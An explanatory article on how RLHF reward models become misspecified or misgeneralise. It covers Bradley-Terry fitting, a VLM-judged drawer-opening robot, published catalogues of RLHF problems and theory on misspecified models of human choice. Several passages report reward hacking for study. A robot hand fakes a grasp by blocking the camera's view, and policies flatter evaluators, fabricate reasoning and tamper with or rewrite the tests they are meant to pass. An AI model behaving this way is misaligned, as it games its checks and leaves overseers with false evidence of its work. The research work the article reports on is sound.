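# Misspecified and misgeneralising feedback models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

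## What a feedback model does, and the two ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number, and the system being trained, called the policy, learns by trial and error to get higher numbers. In RLHF, people instead compare or rate samples of the policy's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and those predictions serve as the policy's reward. Early work used video games and simulated robots. By 2023 RLHF had become the main way of finetuning large language models, as Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

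Feedback models are appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark's hand-written reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both legs.

A feedback model is any model that learns to predict a judge's evaluations. The judge can be a person, a language model, or a vision-language model (VLM), which is a pretrained model that relates images or video to text. A reward model is a feedback model whose output is a number that the policy is trained to increase.

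A feedback model can be wrong even when every judgement it learned from was right. It may be misspecified, meaning that its form cannot express what the judge wants. Or it may misgeneralise, meaning that it fits the judgements but computes the wrong thing in new cases.

### From samples to a trained policy

The procedure starts with samples. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\tau$ for a piece of its behaviour, which could be a short video clip, a single camera image or a written answer. The policy produces two pieces and the judge $J$ returns a label:

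$$\tau_A, \tau_B \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y = f(J, \tau_A, \tau_B, \epsilon)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_A$ and 0 if the judge prefers $\tau_B$. The term $\epsilon$ is noise, since the same judge may answer differently on another day. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Judges could also declare a tie, which counts as $y = 1/2$, or say that they could not tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

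Next comes the reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own. It gives each piece of behaviour a score, and the score of a clip is the sum of the scores of its moments. The judge has supplied choices, though, and no scores, so the designer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P_\phi(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \frac{\exp r_\phi(\tau_A)}{\exp r_\phi(\tau_A) + \exp r_\phi(\tau_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(r_\phi(\tau_B) - r_\phi(\tau_A)\right)}$$

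The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $\tau_A$. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for $\tau_A$ gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

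$$L(\phi) = -\sum \left[\, y \log P_\phi(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) + (1-y) \log P_\phi(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) \,\right]$$

Suppose the model scores $\tau_A$ 2 points higher than $\tau_B$. The pair then adds about 0.13 to the loss if the judge preferred $\tau_A$, and about 2.13 if the judge preferred $\tau_B$. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and the labels can't determine where zero should be. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the researchers chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

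Last, the policy trains on the scores. For language models the usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\phi(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} \,\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy as it stood before this training began (the prompt is left out to keep the notation short). The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The InstructGPT team added this penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A robot policy that starts from random movement has no $\pi_0$ worth staying near, and the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues do without it.

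The steps can also repeat. The judge labels new samples from the improved policy, the reward model is refitted to the enlarged dataset, and the policy resumes training. Lee and colleagues recompute the rewards for all of the policy's stored experience after each refit, so that the policy does not train on outdated rewards.

### Why a model stands between judge and policy

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge's verdicts don't go straight to the policy. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari policies for 50 million timesteps per run. Each human comparison took three to five seconds and covered two clips of 25 timesteps, so covering every timestep once would have taken a million comparisons, or roughly 800 to 1,400 hours of a person's time per run. The team collected 5,500 comparisons, enough to cover about half of one per cent of the timesteps.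 They estimated that 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing, and concluded that further savings on labels would gain them little.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that, besides the cost, a policy that needed a human score after every action would have to wait for each one, and that people find it hard to give such scores consistently. People find comparisons easier, and the reward model converts those comparisons into rewards. It also scores any behaviour immediately, whether or not anyone has judged something like it, so the policy can practise without human supervision.

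Fitting the reward model separately from training the policy is also convenient. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, the fitting step is ordinary supervised learning, so the standard tools apply, and engineers can test the reward model on its own before training any policy on it.

For more than 99 per cent of its experience, the policy trains on predictions from $r_\phi$ that no judge has checked. An error that would matter little in a test set therefore affects what the policy learns to do.

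### Opening a drawer, link by link

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pull open a drawer, with a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge. The VLM's only instruction about the task was the phrase "to open the drawer". Every 4,000 training steps, the program picked 40 random pairs of stored camera images and asked the VLM which image in each pair was closer to the goal, up to a limit of 20,000 questions. The program used the answers to train a small image network, the reward model, and trained the arm on that network's scores.

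The arm did about as well as one trained on comparisons computed from the simulator's own reward. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a rerun of the same code with another VLM, Gemini-1.5-Pro. Compared with the original run, success was similar on the drawer task but lower on a task of pushing a football into a goal.

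Success here depends on four things in sequence: what a person wants, what the judge sees and says, what the reward model learns, and what the policy does. Each of the last three can fail to match the one before it.

Someone who wants a drawer open usually also wants the handle still attached and the vase on top of the cabinet still standing, but the four-word goal mentions neither. The VLM is given only two still images, which don't show how fast or how hard the robot arm pulled. Wang and colleagues had removed the arm from the images to focus the VLM's comparison on the drawer. The VLM can also judge the images incorrectly, and in this experiment its answers became less accurate as the two images showed more similar amounts of progress.

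A human judge can also be misled. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object from two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A reward model that reproduced those people's judgments perfectly would still have taught the policy the wrong behaviour. Fitting the reward model better can't remove such errors, because they come from the judge.

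Misspecification and misgeneralisation arise at the next step, where the reward model is learned from the judge's answers. Reward hacking arises at the last step, when the policy trains on the reward model.

### Where the reward model fails

A feedback model is misspecified when its assumed form is wrong, so that no amount of data makes the fitted model right. The drawer reward model scores one still image at a time. Suppose a person watches the arm at work and always prefers a gentle pull to a violent one. With the arm removed, a frame from a gentle run is identical to a frame from a violent run in which the drawer is equally far out. The two frames get the same score, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 50 per cent probability that the person prefers the gentle pull. More labels can't change this, because no setting of $\phi$ gives one picture two scores. Fixing it requires a different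 form, such as a model that scores clips.

The assumed link between scores and choices can be wrong as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistaken label shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward widens. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is chosen uniformly at random. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,P_\phi + 0.05$, which can never exceed 95 per cent. This mismatch is fairly easy to fix by changing the form of the model, but Casper and colleagues regard others as fundamental, including the attempt to represent many people's disagreements with one reward function.

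Misgeneralisation is a different fault. Even when the model's form is adequate and the labels are correct, the fitted model can compute the wrong thing on cases unlike its training examples (off-distribution cases). If the arm were left in the images for the drawer task, nearly every image of an open drawer would show the robot's hand drawn back, because pulling the hand back opened the drawer. A network that scored the hand's position would agree with the judge almost as often as one that scored the drawer, so their losses would be nearly the same. But if the arm then drew its hand back without touching the handle, the hand-scoring network would give it a high reward. Removing the arm from the images prevents this shortcut, but not others that nobody has thought of.

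Casper and colleagues stress that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with infinite training data. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as where each one sets its zero point. The differences matter when two functions agree on everything the judge labelled but disagree about what the policy will do next. More labels of the old kind will not distinguish the two functions, but labels on the new behaviour might.

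In practice it can be hard to tell whether the error lies in the feedback or in the model trained on it. Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the VLM scored each image from 0 to 1 and the network learned to predict the score. On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout an expert run that opened the drawer completely. They attribute this to the VLM having given mostly zeros during training, so that predicting zero everywhere kept the error small. The network misgeneralised if those zeros were correct scores for closed drawers, but if the VLM had also given zeros to open drawers, the network had accurately learned wrong scores.

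### What the policy adds

A flaw in the reward model does little damage if the policy never produces the outputs it scores wrongly. But policy training searches for high-scoring outputs, whether or not they deserve their scores. The true reward is what people want, and the proxy reward, here $r_\phi$, is the measurable stand-in that training optimises. In reward hacking, the policy raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

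Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They thought this happened because the policy's behaviour had shifted during training, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people have to keep judging the policy's behaviour while it learns.

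A policy can also misgeneralise by itself, and the resulting behaviour may look the same as when the reward model is at fault. Casper and colleagues list policy misgeneralisation separately: even if every reward in training was correct, a policy can learn to pursue some other goal that happened to go along with the right one. For example, if the arm has practised only on cabinets with one drawer and is asked to open the lower drawer of two, it may competently open the upper one because that is nearer. Running the reward model on the new behaviour can show which fault is responsible. If the wrong drawer scores high, the reward model has misgeneralised. If it scores low, the reward model was right and the policy learned the wrong goal from good rewards, so the remedy is more varied practice rather than relabelling old comparisons.

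### When the judge is a machine

With a VLM as the judge, the designer no longer needs a reward model to make up for a shortage of human hours, though Wang and colleagues still had to limit their cloth-folding task to 500 questions because of the usage quota on GPT-4V, the VLM they used for it. The VLM's answers can train a reward model, as in the drawer experiment, or serve directly as the reward, which is called direct querying. A simple related method uses the similarity between an image and a sentence describing the task as the reward, which *Preference VLM* (2025) describes as often too coarse for robot manipulation.

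Direct querying removes $r_\phi$, so there is no longer a model fitted to the judge's answers that could be misspecified or misgeneralise. But the VLM is also a trained model, and the policy now optimises against its answers, including its mistakes.

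## The published catalogues of reward-model failures

The appeal of direct querying depends on which known failures come from the reward model. Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems of RLHF by the step at which they arise and labelled each one "tractable" or "fundamental".

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
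| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 |

The feedback entries range from careless or malicious evaluators to tasks that are too hard for people to judge well. The policy entries include policy misgeneralisation and the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a language model's answers less varied. The reward model has the largest share of fundamental problems, at four out of five. Whether that is a good reason to do without one depends on what "fundamental" means.

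### The test for a fundamental problem

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could deal with it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better RLHF may ease a fundamental problem, but to solve it fully developers have to use another method. Otherwise they have to compensate with other safety measures.

They count a method as RLHF only if it fits a reward model, so direct querying falls outside the definition and might in principle avoid any of the four fundamental problems.

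An appendix to the paper gives a short reason for each label. These are the entries for the reward model and for joint training:

| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's values are difficult to represent with a reward function | Fundamental | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly, and a reward function may be the wrong form for human values |
| A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This is a limitation of AI alignment in general |
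| Reward models can misgeneralise even from correctly labelled data | Fundamental | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot represent infinitely many cases, and deployment always differs from training |
| Optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Reward hacking stays possible as long as the reward model is imperfect |
| Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can carry out thorough, expensive evaluations |
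| Joint training induces distribution shifts | Tractable | Training both models in step, among other strategies, reduces the shift |
| It is difficult to balance efficiency against overfitting by the policy | Tractable | Better training methods can address it |

The first two entries are forms of misspecification. The two joint-training entries concern the feedback loop in which the policy generates the next samples to be judged. Behaviour that the reward model underrates drops out of those samples, so judges stop seeing the alternatives that would have exposed the error. The last entry concerns how often developers collect fresh labels. If they collect them too often, they waste information in the old ones, and if they wait too long, the policy moves to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

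### How soft the line is

Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction is soft and some cases are marginal. They give the example of careless mistakes by human evaluators, which they call tractable because better working conditions and quality checks clearly reduce them, although nothing will eliminate them.

The appendix describes reward misgeneralisation in much the same way, as a problem that better sampling can and should reduce but nothing will eliminate, yet gives it the opposite label. It classes the weakness of policies against deliberate attack as tractable, even though no one has yet managed to guarantee protection against realistic attacks. All three problems would be fundamental if the label depended on whether developers can eliminate them, and tractable if it depended on whether effort helps.

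The entry on a diverse society fits the test even less well. If conflicts between people's values limit AI alignment in general, then giving up RLHF doesn't overcome them. The reason given for misgeneralisation also applies outside RLHF, because every trained model, including a VLM, learns from a finite sample. So a problem labelled "fundamental" persists within RLHF, but it may persist outside RLHF too.

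Evaluation looks harder than its "tractable" label suggests. Developers usually don't know the true reward, so they test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues point out that this test relies on human approval, which the reward model also learned from, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. Paying for more evaluation of the same kind doesn't remove this correlation.

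In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a related difficulty that they call objective mismatch. RLHF relies on the assumption that its separately trained parts fit together, for instance that the reward model captures human preferences and that policy training extracts the right signal from it. Developers train the reward model to predict preferences, but their goal is a good policy. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* therefore calls a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy".

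### Other ways of sorting the failures

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts reward-model failures into three classes: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Pitis calls this workshop paper preliminary. Casper and colleagues' list has no separate entry for ambiguous preferences, but it covers parts of the problem under the context-dependence of human values and the limits of comparisons as feedback.

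Reading notes from 2024 on *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models* give an example from poker. A player with a seven and a two, a very weak hand, bets heavily against a player with two aces before any shared cards are on the table, and wins by luck. A judge comparing outcomes would favour the player with the seven and two, while a judge comparing decisions would favour the player with the aces. Both judgements are reasonable, but training on them would push a policy in opposite directions on risk. The same problem comes up when a language model takes a risky action with a software tool and happens to get the right answer.

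Removing the reward model doesn't resolve this, because the ambiguity comes from the question the judge is asked. A vision-language model (VLM) that compares two final images judges outcomes, so it can reward luck whether or not the designer meant it to.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, similarly divides reward-model failures into a generalisation gap, reward hacking and preference ambiguity. It defines the gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. A developer can therefore measure misgeneralisation, but only by collecting new labels on those outputs.

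Kaufmann and colleagues organise their survey by component: types of feedback, label collection, reward-model training and policy learning. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for a fuller account of the pitfalls. Their subsection on misspecification covers only wrong assumptions about how people give feedback, and its results are less pessimistic than the word "fundamental" suggests. In some cases, a wrong assumption about which options the person was choosing between does no harm. The Boltzmann model, of which Bradley-Terry is the version for pairs, is also robust to a fair range of errors, although this has been proved mainly for the related problem of learning rewards from demonstrations.

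They also treat disagreement between people as a design choice. A developer can learn each labeller's preferences separately or learn the group's average, and some researchers have trained several reward functions and combined them afterwards. Those methods still count as RLHF under Casper and colleagues' definition, so the problem of using a single reward function is tractable if the entry is read literally. Developers would still have to decide whose preferences should win, and they can't settle that by choosing a different model.

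### What the 2026 survey adds

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, extend the catalogue to AI feedback and to verifiable rewards, which come from programs such as unit tests and mathematics checkers. They sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits:

- **Features:** the policy exaggerates surface traits that tend to go with approval, such as length or flattery.
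- **Representations:** the policy gets the rewarded answer without doing the work, for example by inventing the reasoning.
- **The evaluator:** the policy plays on the judge's own biases and blind spots.
- **The environment:** the policy tampers with the tests, logs or camera views on which the judge relies.

Only some of these need a learned reward model. A VLM that judges directly still has biases, and it still depends on a camera.

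The survey calls its explanation the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator reduces a complicated set of wishes to one score, so some bad behaviour receives the same score as good behaviour. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. When developers update the evaluator, the policy adapts again, and the two can end up with the same blind spots. The hypothesis is useful for organising the evidence, but the survey fits existing findings to it and doesn't test it against a rival. In places the survey calls reward hacking "inevitable", which goes further than those findings support.

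The newer work also blurs the distinction between misspecification and misgeneralisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues define reward misspecification as any failure of the proxy to rank outputs as the true reward would, which includes misgeneralisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise uses the term for errors that come from estimating a reward on finite data. The distinction is useful because a developer needs to know which fault is present when choosing between collecting more labels and changing the form of the model.

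### The alternatives, and the bootstrapping objection

Casper and colleagues discuss direct human oversight in a single sentence, where they write that people may need to supply the rewards themselves in some safety-critical situations. This removes the reward model's errors but not the human judge's, and it brings back the labour costs.

In another alternative, closer to direct querying, a developer can write instructions in ordinary language and generate the reward from them, without needing feedback on examples. Casper and colleagues compare this to 2022 work in which prompts guided an AI assistant to pick out responses that broke user-defined rules. They suggest generating rewards this way to avoid the difficulty of fitting a reward function to a narrow kind of feedback, and list no drawbacks.

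Casper and colleagues are more critical of AI feedback in general. It is cheaper and more practical than human feedback, but it still depends on the people who produced the judge's training data and control its prompts. AI judges can also share weaknesses that people don't have, such as vulnerability to certain adversarial attacks, and they disagree with people. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which the disagreement reached 10, 46 and 22 per cent.

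Those figures describe old models on different tasks, so they are weak evidence about a current judge. They should also be compared with human disagreement. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite elsewhere, human annotators disagreed with one another or with the researchers 23 to 37 per cent of the time, and two of the three AI figures are below that range. A low rate of disagreement can still be dangerous if the errors are consistent. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while a single AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

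Casper and colleagues' main objection to AI feedback is the bootstrapping problem. A developer who trains a policy on an AI judge's verdicts first has to know that the judge is aligned. A second AI could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. The checking ends either with people, whose limits were a reason for using AI, or with a model nobody has checked. They conclude that AI feedback can't be a comprehensive solution to alignment.

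That conclusion seems right, but it is a weaker objection to narrow uses. A VLM that judges whether a drawer is open needs only to recognise open drawers, not to have good values in general, and a person can quickly check a sample of its answers. But the sample covers only the images the policy has produced so far.

Some later evidence supports the strongest form of the objection, where a model judges its own outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that in one such system, URPO, purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and they conclude that training still needs external human preference data. A fixed VLM that judges a robot, by contrast, avoids drifting with the policy but can't learn from the mistakes that the policy exposes.

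### How well the labels have held

Later work supports the label on misgeneralisation. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that low training error in a reward model doesn't guarantee low regret, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one. They also proved that similar problems persist with the kinds of policy regularisation commonly used in RLHF. According to the paper's online summary, low error guarantees an accurate reward only where the training data have high coverage, and the policy may reach situations outside those areas.

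Developers can still affect how bad the problem is. Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that seemingly minor design choices substantially change how reward models generalise.

Reward hacking also remains possible in principle. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* models an imperfect reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

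where $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable, $s$ is some irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on what matters. Take $\alpha = 0.5$. An answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ scores 0.45, while one with $q = 0.4$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.7, so training favours the worse answer. The paper constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training.

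Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) developed a remedy within RLHF in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They designed training objectives that use pessimistic estimates of uncertain rewards, and proved that these objectives are robust to over-optimisation. Pessimism helps where the preference data are thin, but it can't correct a score that is wrong because judges confidently approved of the wrong thing.

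Some of the problems that Casper and colleagues labelled tractable now make that label look optimistic. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite work in which refitting the reward model over repeated rounds of RLHF slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Casper and colleagues also labelled evaluators' partial view of what happens as tractable, since developers could show them everything the policy observes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) instead models what evaluators believe the system did, but their feedback still leaves some ambiguity about their values except under certain conditions.

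Similar failures occur outside RLHF, so the "fundamental" label is weakest in suggesting that leaving RLHF would help. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons with no separate reward model, yet Wang, Tian and colleagues report a similar decline in quality when training moves the policy far from its starting point, sometimes before one full pass through the data. Policies have also exploited verifiable rewards, which replace the learned reward model with a program, by guessing answers, fabricating the reasoning behind them and rewriting the tests they were supposed to pass.

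## Misspecification: when the assumed form of the feedback is wrong

Fitting a reward model to comparisons assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, that their choices depend only on information the reward model also receives, that a single reward function can describe what a given person wants, and that the same function works for everybody. None of these assumptions is strictly true. When one fails, the fitting procedure still returns a reward model, and more labels only make it converge more closely on the wrong scores.

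### Comparisons leave out how much is at stake

Casper and colleagues give an example in which a judge compares two types of action. The judge always values type A at 1. Type B is worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise values it at 0. If the judge always picks the action that looks better, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons.

The reward model has only one thing to learn here, the lead $d = r_\phi(A) - r_\phi(B)$. Its average loss per comparison is

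$$L(d) = -0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability that A wins equals the observed 60 per cent:

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A policy that maximises these scores always chooses A, although the judge's own valuations average 4 for B and 1 for A. If B was really worth 10 even when the judge overlooked it, the policy loses still more value.

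Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60-40 split means two options are close in value. Here the split comes from a 9-point preference for B on some occasions and a 1-point preference for A on others, with each occasion counted as one vote. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance.

A judge who made random errors would have given the reward model more information. Suppose the judge's choices had Bradley-Terry noise. When B goes unnoticed, A's 1-point advantage would win only 73 per cent of the time. Otherwise, B's 9-point advantage would almost never lose. A would then win about 44 per cent of all comparisons, and the fitted model would put B ahead by 0.25. This order is right, although the lead is far smaller than the true average gap of 3. With only two options, the size of a gap can be inferred only from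 the judge's random errors, so it can't be learned from a judge who makes none.

A better fitting method can't recover information the labels leave out. If B were worth 2 instead of 10 when the judge noticed it, its average would be 0.8 and A would be the better choice. A would still win 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the labels would be identical, and any method that uses only the labels must get one of the two cases wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no deterministic method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

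They also find that the ordinary fit ranks the options correctly if the unseen influences disturb every option's value independently and in the same way, except with some unusual kinds of noise. The example doesn't meet this condition because the value the judge gives A never varies, while the value given to B switches between 0 and 10.

Asking for scores instead of choices would solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average, which for B is 4. But Casper and colleagues warn that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated, take more effort, differ more between annotators and depend on the order in which examples appear. A compromise is to let people mark how strongly they prefer an option on a slider, though this needs a more complex model of each annotator.

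### How wrong a model of the person can be

The Boltzmann model, which extends Bradley-Terry beyond pairs, assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. A higher $\beta$ means the person picks the better option more reliably. Most of the theory on how much error in such assumptions is tolerable comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward function by watching someone act.

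Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the usual models of human behaviour are robust to, assuming unlimited data. They required the learned reward function either to have the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model of the person | Errors tolerated under the lenient standard | Errors tolerated under the strict standard |
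|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy (the person values variety in their actions as well as reward) | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |
| Optimal (the person never errs) | None | None |

This is a reason to prefer models that allow for mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates these conditions as a full description of the misspecification each model is robust to.

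The tolerance doesn't extend to errors about the person's situation. An inverse reinforcement learning system has to assume a discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future) and how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate found that getting either wrong breaks the guarantee for all three models. In 2022 they expected a small error to do only slight harm.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this expectation fails in the worst case. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank policies the same way. They could not rule out a distance of 0.5, which they describe as very large, no matter how small the error in the discount rate was.

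A short calculation shows where the trouble comes from. Take any reward function and add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. Along any path, the discounted bonuses cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the discount rate is really $\gamma'$, however, the cancellation is incomplete and each move leaves behind

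$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma' = 0.98$ and $\Phi = 1000$ in some state, entering that state earns a spurious reward of 10. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, there is always some reward function for which this spurious reward far outweighs the rest of the reward.

The 2024 paper also proves that small errors in the observed behaviour can produce reward functions with nearly opposite rankings. Two people with very faint but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so their behaviour is hard to tell apart. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores the size of the rewards and counts a reversal as a total failure even if the person would hardly notice it.

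These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some functions in advance might avoid them, provided the true one isn't ruled out. The theorems also don't transfer neatly to RLHF. The result on discounting applies less directly because a judge comparing two finished clips isn't planning future actions. The reassuring result about Boltzmann rationality doesn't carry over to comparisons, as the case of disagreeing judges will show.

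### People who are teaching, and options they never considered

People may also choose their feedback for its effect on the learner. A labeller who wants to eliminate flattery might reject a flattering answer that is otherwise the better of the two, and the reward model would be trained as if the rejection reflected the answer's overall quality. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people literal if they simply pursue the objective and pedagogic if they act to teach it.

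Their example is a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. It should now think it two-thirds likely that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, but should be certain of it if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If the person was just taking a walk and not trying to teach the robot anything, that certainty is unfounded.

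Milli and Dragan prove that the literal reading is the safer mistake. The proof compares how well different pairs of person and robot do together, where each robot is designed for the kind of person it is named after:

| This pair | does at least as well as this pair | because |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and pedagogic robot | Teacher and literal robot | the pedagogic robot is the best response to a teacher |
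| Teacher and literal robot | Literal person and literal robot | a teacher, by definition, helps the literal robot at least as much as a literal person does |
| Literal person and literal robot | Literal person and pedagogic robot | the literal robot is the best response to a literal person |

Reading a teacher literally therefore never does worse than reading a literal person as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment, who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or cost points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves. The literal robot inferred the rules slightly more accurately even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70 per cent of those people behaved more like the pedagogic model than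 the literal one. When they simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, and they attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model.

Replacing a misspecified model of people with a more accurate one can make reward inference worse. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet is worse at inferring the goals behind it. A designer who picks the human model that best predicts choices may therefore not get the one that best recovers the reward.

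A feedback model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

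They simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds containing lava, with 24 trials for each of five kinds of error, and measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the true set of options. Most errors did little harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind. The exception was when the person had overlooked the best option and had also considered options that the robot left out. The average loss was then 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, while the two most similar kinds of error averaged about 0 and 0.23. In the worst cases, the person had picked the least bad of some poor routes, but it was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

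Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average harm is zero under certain symmetrical conditions, one of which is that the person would give the same feedback whichever set of options they had. They suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. RLHF from comparisons mostly avoids the problem because the judge is shown both options. But the judge can still fail to notice what makes one of them good, as happened with B. Casper and colleagues also point out that people who label examples from a fixed list may find that no label fits.

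### What the judge could not see

In the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, the judges needed another view of the hand. Giving the reward model the hand's exact position in three dimensions wouldn't have helped. The model could then have told a false grasp from a real one, but it would still have learned to reward the false grasp because the judges had approved of it.

Casper and colleagues make the broader point that a reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. The two can differ even when people can see everything relevant. They cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check machine-written summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors.

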